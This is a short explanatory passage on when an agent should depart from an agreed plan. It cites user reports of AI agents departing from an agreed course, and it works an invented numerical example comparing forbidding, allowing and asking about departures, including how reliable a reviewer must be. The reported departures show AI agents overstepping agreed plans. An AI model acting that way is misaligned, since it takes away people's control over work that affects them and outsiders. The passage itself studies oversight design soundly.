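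In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% of user reports of agent failures described a departure from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, while only 0.5% described a failure to adapt. These reports may undercount failures to adapt, because users may not notice an improvement that an agent never tried.

An invented calculation shows how the utility could weigh the two risks. Suppose the crew thinks of ten departures from Plan A. Nine would each add 0.3 to its value, and the tenth, draining into the stream, would subtract 9. Suppose also that the delay from each request for approval subtracts 0.2 and, for now, that the reviewer always decides correctly.

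| Rule | Value of Plan A |
|---|---|
| Forbid every departure | 6.0 |
| Allow every departure | −0.3 |
| Ask about all ten | 6.7 |
| Ask only about the two that affect outsiders | 8.3 |

Asking selectively does best if the rule correctly identifies the departures that affect outsiders and the reviewer is reliable enough. If the reviewer sometimes approves the stream, asking about all ten departures is better than forbidding them only if the reviewer catches that mistake more than 92% of the time. Asking about only two causes less delay, which lowers this threshold to about 74%. A utility with a weak reviewer may therefore do better to forbid departures that could harm outsiders, even if it loses some improvements.

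Waiting for an answer can also do harm. If the crew stops with a trench open and the town's water off, the harm from the delay could be far greater than 0.2. The approved plan should therefore include steps for leaving the site safe while the crew waits, and list the emergency repairs the crew can make without asking.
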